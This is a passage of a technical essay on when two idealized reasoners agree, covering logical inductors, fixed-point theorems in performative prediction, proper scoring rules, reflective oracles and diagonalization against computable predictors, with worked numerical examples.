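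The second part scales down a trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. The third part merges all the efficient traders into one "trading firm". It lists them, makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, and weights the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the traders together can lose at most $2. If any one of them exploited the market, its gains would eventually outweigh those losses, and the firm would exploit the market too. But the market maker sets its prices so that the firm can't exploit the market, so no efficient trader can either.

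Suppose the firm has only two traders, which bet on one sentence. At price p, the first trader's demand is 0.6 − p shares and the second's is 2 × (0.3 − p). Their total demand is 1.2 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.40. This price is a weighted average of the traders' estimates, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second counts double because that trader bets twice as heavily.

A and B could both run this algorithm and still start with different prices if they list the traders in different orders, because the order determines the weights. The order matters much as the choice of programming language did for Solomonoff's predictor.

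### What two logical inductors must share

Let A and B be logical inductors over the same deductive process, which eventually lists every theorem of a consistent set of axioms. Pₙ(φ) is the probability A assigns to the sentence φ on day n, and Qₙ(φ) is the probability B assigns to it.

The price of each sentence converges. If A's price for φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Since it would never own more than one share, it could make unlimited profit with limited risk.

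If φ is a theorem, its price tends to 1. If the price converged to 0.9 instead, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day for about 90 cents, gaining 10 cents each time. By the same reasoning, the price of any sentence that the axioms refute tends to 0. A and B therefore have the same limiting probability for every sentence that the axioms prove or refute.

This is a weak result on its own, because a reasoner that gave every sentence probability 0 until it saw a proof, and 1 afterwards, would have the same limits. Logical inductors also agree before they see the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. They call this provability induction.

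"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the statement that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. φₙ is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. Suppose A's price for φₙ on day n were below 0.95 for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents, and then repeat this with the next statement priced below 0.95. So A can price φₙ that low only finitely often. The same argument applies to B and to any threshold below 1, so the gap between their prices on day n, which is at most (1 − Pₙ(φₙ)) + (1 − Qₙ(φₙ)), tends to zero. A and B might already agree on φ₅₀ by day 50, even if neither will prove it until day 2⁵⁰.

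A and B will also learn that exactly one of the three outputs occurs, so each agent's three probabilities will add up to nearly 1. But this theorem constrains only the sum. On day n, A might give the outputs probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while B gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

If the answers look random, both agents must converge on the right frequency. Take the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no agent could calculate the n-th of these digits by day n. Let φₙ state that this digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues call a series pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to an inductor, if a fraction p of it is true in the long run and the same holds for every infinite subsequence that an efficient method could select, even a method that uses the inductor's own prices. The inductor's price for φₙ on day n then tends to p. If p is 1/10, for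 instance, and the price were to keep dropping below 9 cents, a trader could buy each time it did. About a tenth of those shares would pay out $1, so the trader would gain at least a cent per share on average.

If the digits of π are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 for both A and B, both will assign φₙ a probability of about 10% until they can calculate the answer. The theorem assumes this pseudorandomness, which nobody has proved for π.

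To cover weather forecasts, we can add symbols that the axioms imply nothing about, one for "it rains on day k" for each k. A's limiting prices then define a probability for every possible weather record. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this probability is always greater than some fixed fraction of the probability a universal predictor gives the same record, so the error bound from the previous section applies. If a computable process produces the weather, forecasts based on A's limiting prices and on B's will both approach the true probabilities. But each agent would reach its limiting prices only after unlimited thought, and neither can calculate them exactly.

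### Sentences that the axioms leave open

The limiting price of an independent sentence φ is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose A's price for φ tended to 0. A trader could spend at most 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, at most 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Because the axioms never refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid out, and the number of shares would grow without limit.

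The price also has a lower bound, which depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs φ. This bound includes a constant that can differ from one inductor to another, so it does little to make A and B agree.

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat showed that logical inductors can disagree widely in the limit about infinite strings of 0s and 1s. For any probability distribution over such strings, any finite list of questions about the opening digits and any margin of error, there is a logical inductor whose limiting answers all match the distribution's to within that margin. In mathematical terms, the set of limits is dense in the weak topology.

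The proof adds one more trader to the firm and gives it no fixed budget. Suppose we want A to hold an independent sentence φ at 0.9. At price p, the new trader buys 0.9 − p shares, or sells p − 0.9 if the price is too high. If the price is 0.80, it buys a tenth of a share. It then gains 2 cents if φ is true and loses 8 cents if φ is false. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, these average to a gain of 1 cent. In general the weighted average is

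0.9 × (0.9 − p)(1 − p) − 0.1 × (0.9 − p)p = (0.9 − p)²

which is never negative.

The market maker keeps the whole firm's gains below $1, and the other traders can't lose more than $2 combined, so the new trader can never gain more than $3 in any plausible world. If the price settled at 0.80, the trader would gain about 2 cents a day in the worlds where φ is true and pass $3 within half a year. If it settled above 0.9, the trader's gains would be unlimited in the worlds where φ is false. The price must therefore settle at exactly 0.9.

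The new trader's losses must also be limited, or the other traders could exploit the market at its expense. Since its weighted average result is never negative and it gains at most $3 if φ is true, it loses at most 0.9 × 3/0.1 = $27 if φ is false. This limits the other traders' profits too, so A is still a logical inductor. We can build B in the same way to hold φ at 0.1.

For example, φ could be the statement that arithmetic never leads to a contradiction. If φ is true, A and B will both become almost certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a trillion characters, or shorter than any other length a program can calculate. But A's probability for φ itself will tend to 0.9 and B's to 0.1. B's confidence that arithmetic is inconsistent will therefore approach 90%, even though B expects no proof of a contradiction within any length it can calculate.

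The same construction works for a factual claim that neither the axioms nor any available record bears on, such as whether it rained on a particular field in the year 900. A and B can think about the question forever and keep their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1.

Eisenstat also showed that this freedom has a limit. Some infinite strings are so complicated that no program could produce them, even by guessing each digit and revising the guess finitely many times. A probability distribution can be certain of such a string, but every logical inductor gives the string a limiting probability of zero. If an inductor gave it a positive limiting probability, the string would have more than half the probability of all strings that share some opening segment with it. A program could then find every later digit by checking which value the inductor's prices favoured as they improved, which is impossible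 for such a string. Inductors can therefore come close to this distribution on any finite list of questions, but not on the whole string at once.

### An inductor that always knows sooner

A and B can also disagree persistently about sentences that the axioms do settle. Eisenstat asked whether averaging two logical inductors over the same deductive process always produces a logical inductor. Scott Garrabrant answers in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* that it does not always do so.

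His counterexample uses inductors of unequal strength. A is an ordinary logical inductor. Let φₙ be the sentence "A's price for φₙ on day n is below 1/2." If the price were clearly below 1/2, φₙ would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above 1/2, they would sell. A's price therefore tends to 1/2. But φₙ is still either true or false, and anyone with enough time to calculate A's price precisely can find out which.

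B runs the same kind of algorithm, but its traders have enough time each day to calculate A's prices. Since B resists these stronger traders as well as all the efficient ones, it is also a logical inductor. Its price for φₙ on day n tends to the right answer:

| If φₙ is | A's price | B's price | Average | A trader facing the average can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | about 0.50 | about 1 | about 0.75 | buy, and gain about 25 cents |
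| false | about 0.50 | about 0 | about 0.25 | sell, and gain about 25 cents |

The average price shows which way each sentence will be settled, but it is still off by about 25 cents. A trader can buy one share when the average is about 0.75 or sell one when it is about 0.25, wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, and repeat. This strategy exploits the average market, although no efficient trader exploits A or B. Moving A's prices halfway to B's would therefore make A's beliefs more accurate on these sentences but also exploitable.

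A and B eventually agree about each individual φₙ, but their prices for φₙ on day n differ by about 1/2, however large n becomes. Provability induction doesn't prevent this disagreement because no efficient program can list only the true sentences in the series.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* leaves open whether averaging would work for inductors that can "see each other", so that traders in each market can use the other's prices. The following argument, which doesn't come from a published source, indicates that such inductors would eventually agree anyway on any efficiently listed series of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. Suppose inductor A's price for the day's sentence were at least 10 cents lower than inductor B's infinitely often. Each time, one trader could buy a share from A while another sold one to B, and both could hold their positions until the sentence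 was proved or disproved. Either way, their combined profit would be at least 10 cents. If each staked a small enough fixed fraction of its wealth, neither would ever lose more than it started with, and the product of their fortunes would grow without limit. At least one of them would therefore exploit its market. So if the inductors are secure against both traders, a gap that large can't occur infinitely often.

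### When the order of proofs matters

A logical inductor's prices converge regardless of the order in which the deductive process lists theorems. The probabilities of some Bayesian reasoners may not. Abram Demski showed that someone can push them up and down forever by proving only true theorems to the reasoner in a carefully chosen order.

Suppose a reasoner has a computable prior over sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives every consistent sentence a nonzero probability. When it sees a proof of a theorem, it updates on the theorem by Bayes' rule. Let φ be an independent sentence with probability 1/2. The manipulator looks for a sentence ψ that φ implies, but whose probability given φ is at most 1/2. Such a sentence always exists, because otherwise a program could use the reasoner's probabilities to separate the sentences φ implies from those it refutes, which a standard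 theorem of logic rules out.

The manipulator then proves "if φ, then ψ". This eliminates the cases in which φ is true and ψ is false, which made up at least half of φ's probability, and leaves all the cases in which φ is false. The odds on φ therefore fall by at least half, from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower, and its probability drops to at most 1/3. A second such theorem brings it down to at most 1/5, and a third to at most 1/9. The manipulator can then do the same with "not φ" to push φ's probability back up, and alternate between the two forever. Two reasoners with the same prior and the same axioms could therefore assign very different probabilities to φ at any time, just because they had read the proofs in a different order.

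Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this. The reasoner assumes that the announcer of theorems picks sentences at random, using fixed weights, and skips any that contradict earlier ones. It updates on the announcer's choice of sentence, not just on the sentence being true. Suppose φ has a weight of 1%. Unless the announcements have already ruled φ out, the next one has at least a 1% chance of being φ, so the reasoner's probability for φ can't fall below 1%. The weight of "not φ" sets an upper limit in the same way.

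The probabilities also converge. After any set of announcements, the reasoner's probability for φ depends only on which sentences the announcer has chosen, not their order. The first time the announcer draws φ itself, φ is settled, because it is either accepted or contradicts something already accepted. Only finitely many draws therefore matter, and as the proofs accumulate, the reasoner learns which of those draws the axioms would exclude. Two such reasoners with the same weights end up with the same probability for φ even if they read the proofs in different orders. If their weights differ, their final probabilities for an independent sentence can differ.

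### Trusting one's own later beliefs

Löb's theorem prevents a program from proving that whatever it proves is true. Logical inductors can have a weaker, probabilistic kind of confidence in themselves. Let f(n) be some day after day n, chosen by a rule that isn't too slow to compute. Write Eₙ for an expected value according to A's prices on day n. For any efficiently listed series of sentences φₙ, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

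Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

where ≈ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows. They call this "no expected net update". If A expects its price for φₙ on day f(n) to be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, its price today should be about 0.6. Once A has learned how its own prices behave, it won't hold one opinion today while expecting, on average, to hold a higher one later.

The self-trust theorem adds that A expects its later opinions to be right:

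Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)]

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is at or below p, and rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range above p. The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to zero. Roughly, if we tell A that it will later give φₙ a probability above 95%, A will give φₙ a probability of at least about 95% now, even if its current probability for φₙ is low.

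The theorem uses a gradual threshold because of paradoxical sentences. Let χₙ state that A's price for χₙ on day n will be below 0.8. For the reason given in the case of 1/2, this price tends to 0.8, and it gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it is on. Let φₙ state that A's price for φₙ on the later day f(n) will be below 0.5. If A learned that this later price would be at least 0.5, it should conclude that φₙ is false instead of deferring to its later self. If A learned only that the later price would be extremely close to 0.5, its current price for φₙ should be about 0.5. The gradual threshold gives A only the second kind of information, so the theorem still holds.

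### Trusting a different inductor

Both theorems compare A's prices with the same market's prices on a later day. They apply if A keeps running the same algorithm, but not if it switches to another one on day 400. Demski and colleagues' 2025 work on trust in self-modifying agents doesn't cover that case either, because their agents judge every change by one original prior.

A logical inductor can't trust every other logical inductor the way it trusts itself. Suppose A's probability for an independent sentence φ tends to 0.1 and B's tends to 0.9. From some day onwards, B's probability is always above 0.85, and a calculation can prove this for each particular day. By provability induction, A learns to be nearly certain of these facts in advance. If A trusted B as it trusts itself, it would raise its own probability for φ to at least 0.85. But A's probability tends to 0.1, so A disagrees with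 B even though it knows what B will think. By A's limiting probabilities, B's forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.73 and A's own has one of 0.09, so A has no reason to adopt B's opinion of φ.

A can still prefer B's opinion on other questions. In Garrabrant's counterexample, B's prices for the self-referring sentences approach the right answers, and a calculation can verify this for each sentence. A will therefore learn to expect a penalty near zero for B's forecasts, compared with 0.25 for its own forecasts of about 1/2. A can't calculate B's price in time to copy it, but it could choose B as its successor for these sentences, just as it could install a successor that factorized 8,051.

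### Repeated rewriting and the time agreement takes

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and it would still meet the criterion. So A and B can both be logical inductors without agreeing about anything on any particular day.

A can therefore also switch safely between logical inductors a finite number of times, as long as they all use the same deductive process. After the last switch, A's prices are those of a single inductor, and the earlier days are a finite number of exceptions.

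If A keeps switching forever, checking that each successor meets the logical induction criterion is not enough, just as it wasn't enough for an agent to check that each successor was a universal predictor. For each day k, there is a logical inductor that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero on day k and behaves sensibly on every other day. Suppose A installs the first of these on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. A's price for "1 + 1 = 2" is then zero every day, and a trader that buys a share each day exploits it.

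A also cannot skip ahead to the beliefs it is approaching. No program can compute all of A's limiting prices, because they would separate the theorems from the refuted sentences, which no program can do. Even if A could obtain these prices and use them every day from then on, the resulting market would not be a logical inductor.

To see why, take ten yes-or-no questions for which the axioms allow every combination of answers. There are 1,024 combinations, so at least one has a price of no more than 1/1,024. A trader spends $1 on it and gets at least 1,024 shares, which are worth $1,024 or more in some plausible world. Because the prices never change, the trader can sell the shares the next day and recover its dollar. It then does the same with eleven questions, then twelve, and so on. It never risks more than $1, but its best plausible net worth has no upper limit, so by the definition it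 exploits the market. In an ordinary inductor, the price can fall before the trader sells. The criterion is strict here because it counts the trader's worth in the most favourable plausible world, however improbable.

A's chain of daily beliefs settles, in the sense used at the start, but its limit fails the test that A's beliefs passed along the way. An agent that accepted only logical inductors as successors would therefore have to reject the beliefs it converges to.

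The theorems also give little idea of how long agreement takes. They guarantee that A's prices for an efficiently listed series of theorems will eventually stay within any chosen margin of 1, but not by which day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate such a day for every theorem and margin. If one could, we could test any sentence by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day after the calculated one when the price is outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. Otherwise, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds for a small enough margin. But no program can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem when the axioms include ordinary arithmetic.

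The algorithm may be able to converge faster if it uses more computing time per day, but the paper leaves that trade-off as an open problem. It also describes the algorithm as impractical. The market maker finds its prices by brute-force search, and the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

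## Fixed-point theorems: forecasts that affect what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper prints A's forecast of the chance that a local bank will suffer a run that day. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If A announces a probability of q, the actual chance of a run is

f(q) = 3q² − 2q³

If A announces 0.7, for example, the chance becomes 0.784, so the forecast is too low. A's forecast is accurate only if f(q) = q, or equivalently q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) = 0, which gives q = 0, 1/2 or 1.

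Suppose A keeps each forecast until it has measured how often runs occur under it, and then announces that frequency instead. (The bank reopens after every run.) B does the same for an identical bank in another town. A starts at 0.45 and B at 0.55:

| Revisions | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

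A becomes certain that there will be no run, B becomes certain that there will be one, and both are right. A program that started at exactly 1/2 would stay there. But f has a slope of 1.5 at that point, so each revision multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by about 1.5.

When a forecast has no effect on the outcome, a proper scoring rule gives a predictor no reason to change its forecast, so every probability is a fixed point. Here the forecast does affect the outcome, and only three probabilities are fixed points. Revision therefore changes most forecasts, but it can also move two that started close together further apart.

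This result is compatible with the merging theorems because A and B read different records. If they exchanged records, each would see that the other's forecast was correct in the town where it was printed. And if one newspaper printed both forecasts and depositors responded to the average, A and B would measure the same frequency and agree after one revision.

### Existence, uniqueness and convergence

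Brouwer's theorem, which supplied the logical inductor's prices, guarantees at least one fixed point if two conditions hold. The resulting chance must change without jumps as the forecast changes. The possible forecasts must also form a solid region without holes or missing edges, and revision must never lead outside it. For a single probability, the graph of f shows why. It starts at or above the diagonal line f(q) = q and ends at or below it, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal at a fixed point. The theorem extends this to forecasts about any finite number of outcomes.

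*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the probability of the outcome jumps. The outcome is certain to be 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and certain to be 0 otherwise. This could happen if a central bank rescued the local bank whenever the newspaper put the chance of a run at 1/2 or more, and a run always followed a lower forecast. No forecast is accurate, and under repeated revision the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

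Kakutani's theorem covers cases in which a forecast permits a range of chances instead of determining one. The theorem requires that every forecast permit at least one chance, that the permitted chances have no gaps between them, and that if a series of forecasts and permitted chances approaches a limit, the limiting forecast permit the limiting chance. Under these conditions, at least one forecast is among the chances it permits. Suppose the central bank may toss a coin, with any odds it likes, when the forecast is exactly 1/2. That forecast then permits every chance from 0 to 1, and it is accurate if the coin is fair. But if A starts at 0.45, its forecast still jumps to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1, so A would never find the accurate forecast this way.

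Banach's contraction theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated revision approaches it from any starting forecast. The theorem requires some number c below 1 such that revising any two forecasts leaves them at most c times as far apart as before. Two fixed points would violate this condition, because revision would leave them exactly as far apart as they were.

The original bank fails this condition because its steepest slope is 1.5. Suppose deposit insurance halves the chance of a run at every forecast, from f(q) to f(q)/2. The steepest slope is then 0.75, and the only fixed point is 0. A's forecast falls from 0.45 to 0.21 and then 0.06, while B's falls from 0.55 to 0.29 and then 0.10. Both forecasts converge to 0, even though A and B never see each other's records.

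### Repeated retraining

Perdomo and colleagues apply the contraction theorem to machine learning. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default may charge the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on the new data, the new model will change the data again.

Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Retraining chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable model, and that retraining converges to it from any starting model, if

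ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If we move the parameters by a distance d, the distribution of data moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- β limits how abruptly the loss can change. If the parameters or the data move by a distance d, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the parameters) changes by at most βd.
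- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. At every point, it must curve at least as much as the parabola γx²/2.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the condition makes retraining a contraction. Their bound guarantees that the distance to the stable model falls by a factor of 1,000 within 14 retrainings if εβ/γ is 0.5, and within 70 if it is 0.9. When each retraining uses a finite sample, the model comes within any chosen distance of the stable one with high probability if ε < γ/(2β) and the samples are large enough.

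When the forecast is for a single yes-or-no event and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires the slope of f to be below 1 everywhere. The insured bank meets this condition, but the original bank doesn't.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the loss is βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss has no curvature. When y is positive, the best θ is −1, which makes y negative, so the next θ is 1. Unless the model starts at 0, the only stable point, it alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small its effect on the data.

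Later work confirms some of these limits and relaxes others. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly each time instead of fully retraining it, can also fail to converge when ε is at least γ/β. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a case with no stable point. But *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes a slightly different assumption about how the data respond to the model, and proves that retraining can then converge even if the loss isn't convex. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the original condition as guaranteeing convergence only when all the assumptions hold. The process can still settle without that guarantee, as in the bank run, where both chains settle but on different forecasts.

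Two agents can also converge on the same forecast when it is the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. For example, suppose announcing a probability q for an event makes its chance 0.1 + 0.8q. Retraining brings every forecaster to 0.5, which is accurate but has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing 1 would make the chance 0.9 and the expected penalty only 0.1.

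### When an accurate forecast doesn't score best

Retraining treats the data as given when it chooses the next model. An agent that understands its own influence could instead choose the announcement with the best expected score after taking its effect into account. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for announcing q is

f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))²

This is the formula behind the self-endorsement theorem, with f(q) in place of a fixed probability p. The forecast can now change the first term, so the agent gains by making the event more predictable. If the agent slightly exaggerates an accurate forecast, it adds almost nothing to the second term, because the error is squared. But the first term changes in direct proportion to the exaggeration, unless the event's chance is exactly 1/2 or doesn't respond to the forecast.

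For example, suppose that announcing a forecast q makes the probability of an event 0.5 + 0.2q, as in one version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues. The only accurate forecast is 0.625, which has an expected penalty of 0.2344. Announcing 0.667 makes the probability 0.633 and gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.2333.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem affects every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. For any such score and any fixed point that gives each outcome a positive probability, they construct an f with that single fixed point for which some other announcement scores better. This f is a contraction, so even a weak influence is enough to cause the problem. They also show that for a smooth f drawn at random from a broad class, with probability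 1 no such fixed point gives the best score. In 948 randomly generated problems with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced.

Their bank-run example has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated revision moves any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. We calculate from their formula that a forecaster seeking the best Brier score would announce that a run is certain. That announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6%, so the expected penalty is 0.054. An accurate forecast of 0.1 has a higher expected penalty, 0.09, but the bank would probably survive.

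For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to choose a score that makes the best-scoring announcement as close to accurate as we like, provided we know a limit on the slope of f. Such scores are impractical because their penalties vary enormously. For example, a mistake near a probability of 2/3 might have to be penalized vastly more than the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f within such a limit.

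An agent that optimizes its score therefore usually sacrifices some accuracy, but this can help two agents agree. If A and B know the same f and use the same score, and one announcement is best, both will choose it, whatever forecasts they started with. If several announcements tie for best, they can still disagree. For example, if the chance is 0.1 + 0.8q, announcing 0 and announcing 1 both have an expected penalty of 0.1, so A could choose one and B the other. Retraining would have brought both agents to 0.5.

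### Agents that predict one another

Forecasts also affect outcomes when two agents predict each other's choices. In the game of matching pennies, A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each could predict the other's choice with certainty. Then no pair of definite choices is consistent with both predictions, because whichever agent was going to lose would foresee it and switch. The agents can't solve this problem by running each other's code, because A would simulate B simulating A, without end.

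*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves this with an oracle whose answers can be random. Each query is a question of whether a given machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M's probability of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any odds.

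The machine described earlier asks an oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine prints a 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, the machine's probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, a contradiction. An r above 1/2 fails in the same way. But if r is 1/2, the machine's probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle can answer at random. Randomizing removes the paradox for the same reason that a coin toss allowed an accurate forecast of the central bank's rescue policy. In logical induction, the probabilities assigned to paradoxical sentences similarly converge to the threshold.

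Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. In their proof, each point lists the oracle's answer probabilities for every possible query and the output probabilities of every machine. The rules determine which points each point permits. A fixed point is one that permits itself, and it gives an oracle that obeys all the rules.

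There can be many such oracles, since Kakutani's theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Suppose a machine asks the oracle the same question about itself but follows the answer, printing a 1 if the oracle answers yes. The oracle can answer yes always, never, or half the time, and each policy makes its own answers correct. These policies correspond to the three fixed points of the bank run.

Different reflective oracles can also give different forecasts of the same game. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that every equilibrium of the game has an oracle that produces it. Suppose A and B each choose one of two radio channels and earn a dollar if they choose the same one. This game has three equilibria: both choose channel 1, both choose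 channel 2, or each tosses a fair coin. If A consulted an oracle that puts both on channel 1 and B consulted one that puts both on channel 2, each would be certain of the other's choice and wrong about it, because a reflective oracle is reliable only about machines that use the same oracle.

### Learning to predict another learner

Real agents rarely know each other's strategies in advance. Kalai and Lehrer's result on repeated games applies to such agents if their beliefs don't rule out the strategies they actually use. For years, this condition was hard to satisfy for any large set of strategies.

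The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difficulty. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose A and B consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until day t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever probabilities A gives to B's possible values of t, A's best reply is also on the list, so B's beliefs allow for it. If the list also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, A's best reply may not be on the list.

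Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use reflective oracles to build a list of strategies that contains its own best replies. The list consists of every strategy that a machine with access to one particular reflective oracle could follow. It includes all computable strategies and, for every prior over the list that a program can approximate from below, a strategy that is optimal under that prior. A and B can therefore weight the strategies differently and still each give the other's strategy some probability.

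Their main result concerns agents that don't know the rules of the game either and that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, which keeps the agent exploring. In any computable environment with several such agents, the probability that an agent's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best reply to the others approaches 1.

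Agents that always take the action they currently think best may not reach this outcome. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies whose dogmatic priors keep each to a fixed routine. A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while B always chooses heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds. B could win every round by responding to A's obvious pattern but, like the program that never tried the radar, it never learns this.

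Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove a convergence result that the 2016 paper had suggested without a full proof. If purely Bayesian players know the rules of the repeated game, observe one another's actions and have suitable priors over the strategies available with a shared reflective oracle, then with probability 1 their play eventually resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had also assumed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues show is unnecessary.

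None of these results determines which equilibrium the agents reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers may end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. One pair of agents could learn to expect cooperation while another learned to expect defection. Each agent would predict its partner's moves well, but the two pairs would hold opposite beliefs about how agents like them behave.

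### What could lead two agents to the same fixed point

All the results on reflective oracles assume that the agents share one. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibria arise naturally in their model only to the extent that a common oracle is natural. But agents could approach a common oracle without receiving it from anyone. Leike and colleagues describe a program that searches for one. It guesses answer probabilities for the first few queries, runs the machines for a limited time to check whether the guesses are consistent, and then adds more queries. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another guess. The guesses eventually settle on a single reflective oracle.

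If A and B ran this search in the same order, they would approach the same oracle, although neither could tell how close its current guesses were. If they tried the candidates in different orders, they could end up with different oracles, much as the order of traders matters for logical inductors. Their disagreement would not extend to processes whose probabilities a program can calculate without an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any such process, there is a machine that gives the right probabilities whichever reflective oracle it uses.

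A common selection rule would also work. If A and B both know f, they can calculate the bank's three fixed points and both announce the lowest. Accuracy doesn't supply such a rule, because 0 and 1 both have an expected Brier penalty of zero. A shared goal, such as the bank's survival, might supply one. A scoring rule might too, since Oesterheld and colleagues note that the scores they designed for yes-or-no events favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

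They see an advantage in methods like repeated retraining, which leave the choice of fixed point to accidents such as the starting forecast. A predictor that doesn't select among fixed points can't select one to serve a goal of its own. But A and B then need the same accidents to agree. Retraining may also leave them without the information needed to apply a selection rule later. For example, after A's forecasts have fallen from 0.45 to 0, A has no record of how depositors respond to a forecast of 0.9.

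Communication can supply that missing information, because A could read B's records. It can also help A and B choose the same forecast. In Aumann's theorem, exchanging forecasts produces agreement because each announcement reveals evidence. Here A and B could share all their evidence and know f exactly, and they would still have to choose which forecast to publish. If they averaged their starting forecasts before retraining, they would follow the same path from then on, even in separate towns. But averaging could lead to a bad outcome. With starting forecasts of 0.45 and 0.60, both would begin at 0.525 and, after repeated revision, correctly predict runs that their own forecasts had caused.

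## Limits set by finite computation and memory

Real programs cannot consult a reflective oracle or weigh every computable process. They have limited time to produce each forecast, and their code and records must fit in finite memory. Because of these limits, A and B can read the same record forever and still disagree about what comes next.

### A sequence that contradicts a predictor

Suppose A uses a computable method to forecast a sequence of 0s and 1s. Anyone with a copy of A's code can write a program that always contradicts it:

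1. Run A on the digits printed so far (none, at the start) to get its probability that the next digit is a 1.
2. If this probability is above 1/2, print a 0. Otherwise, print a 1.
3. Return to step 1.

The predictor A never gives the actual digit a probability above 0.5, so its Brier penalty is at least 0.25 every day. A program that always assigned 0.5 would do at least as well. This type of argument, called diagonalization, proves that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

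The sequence can be simple. If A uses Laplace's rule, its forecasts for a 1 are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, and the program prints 101010…

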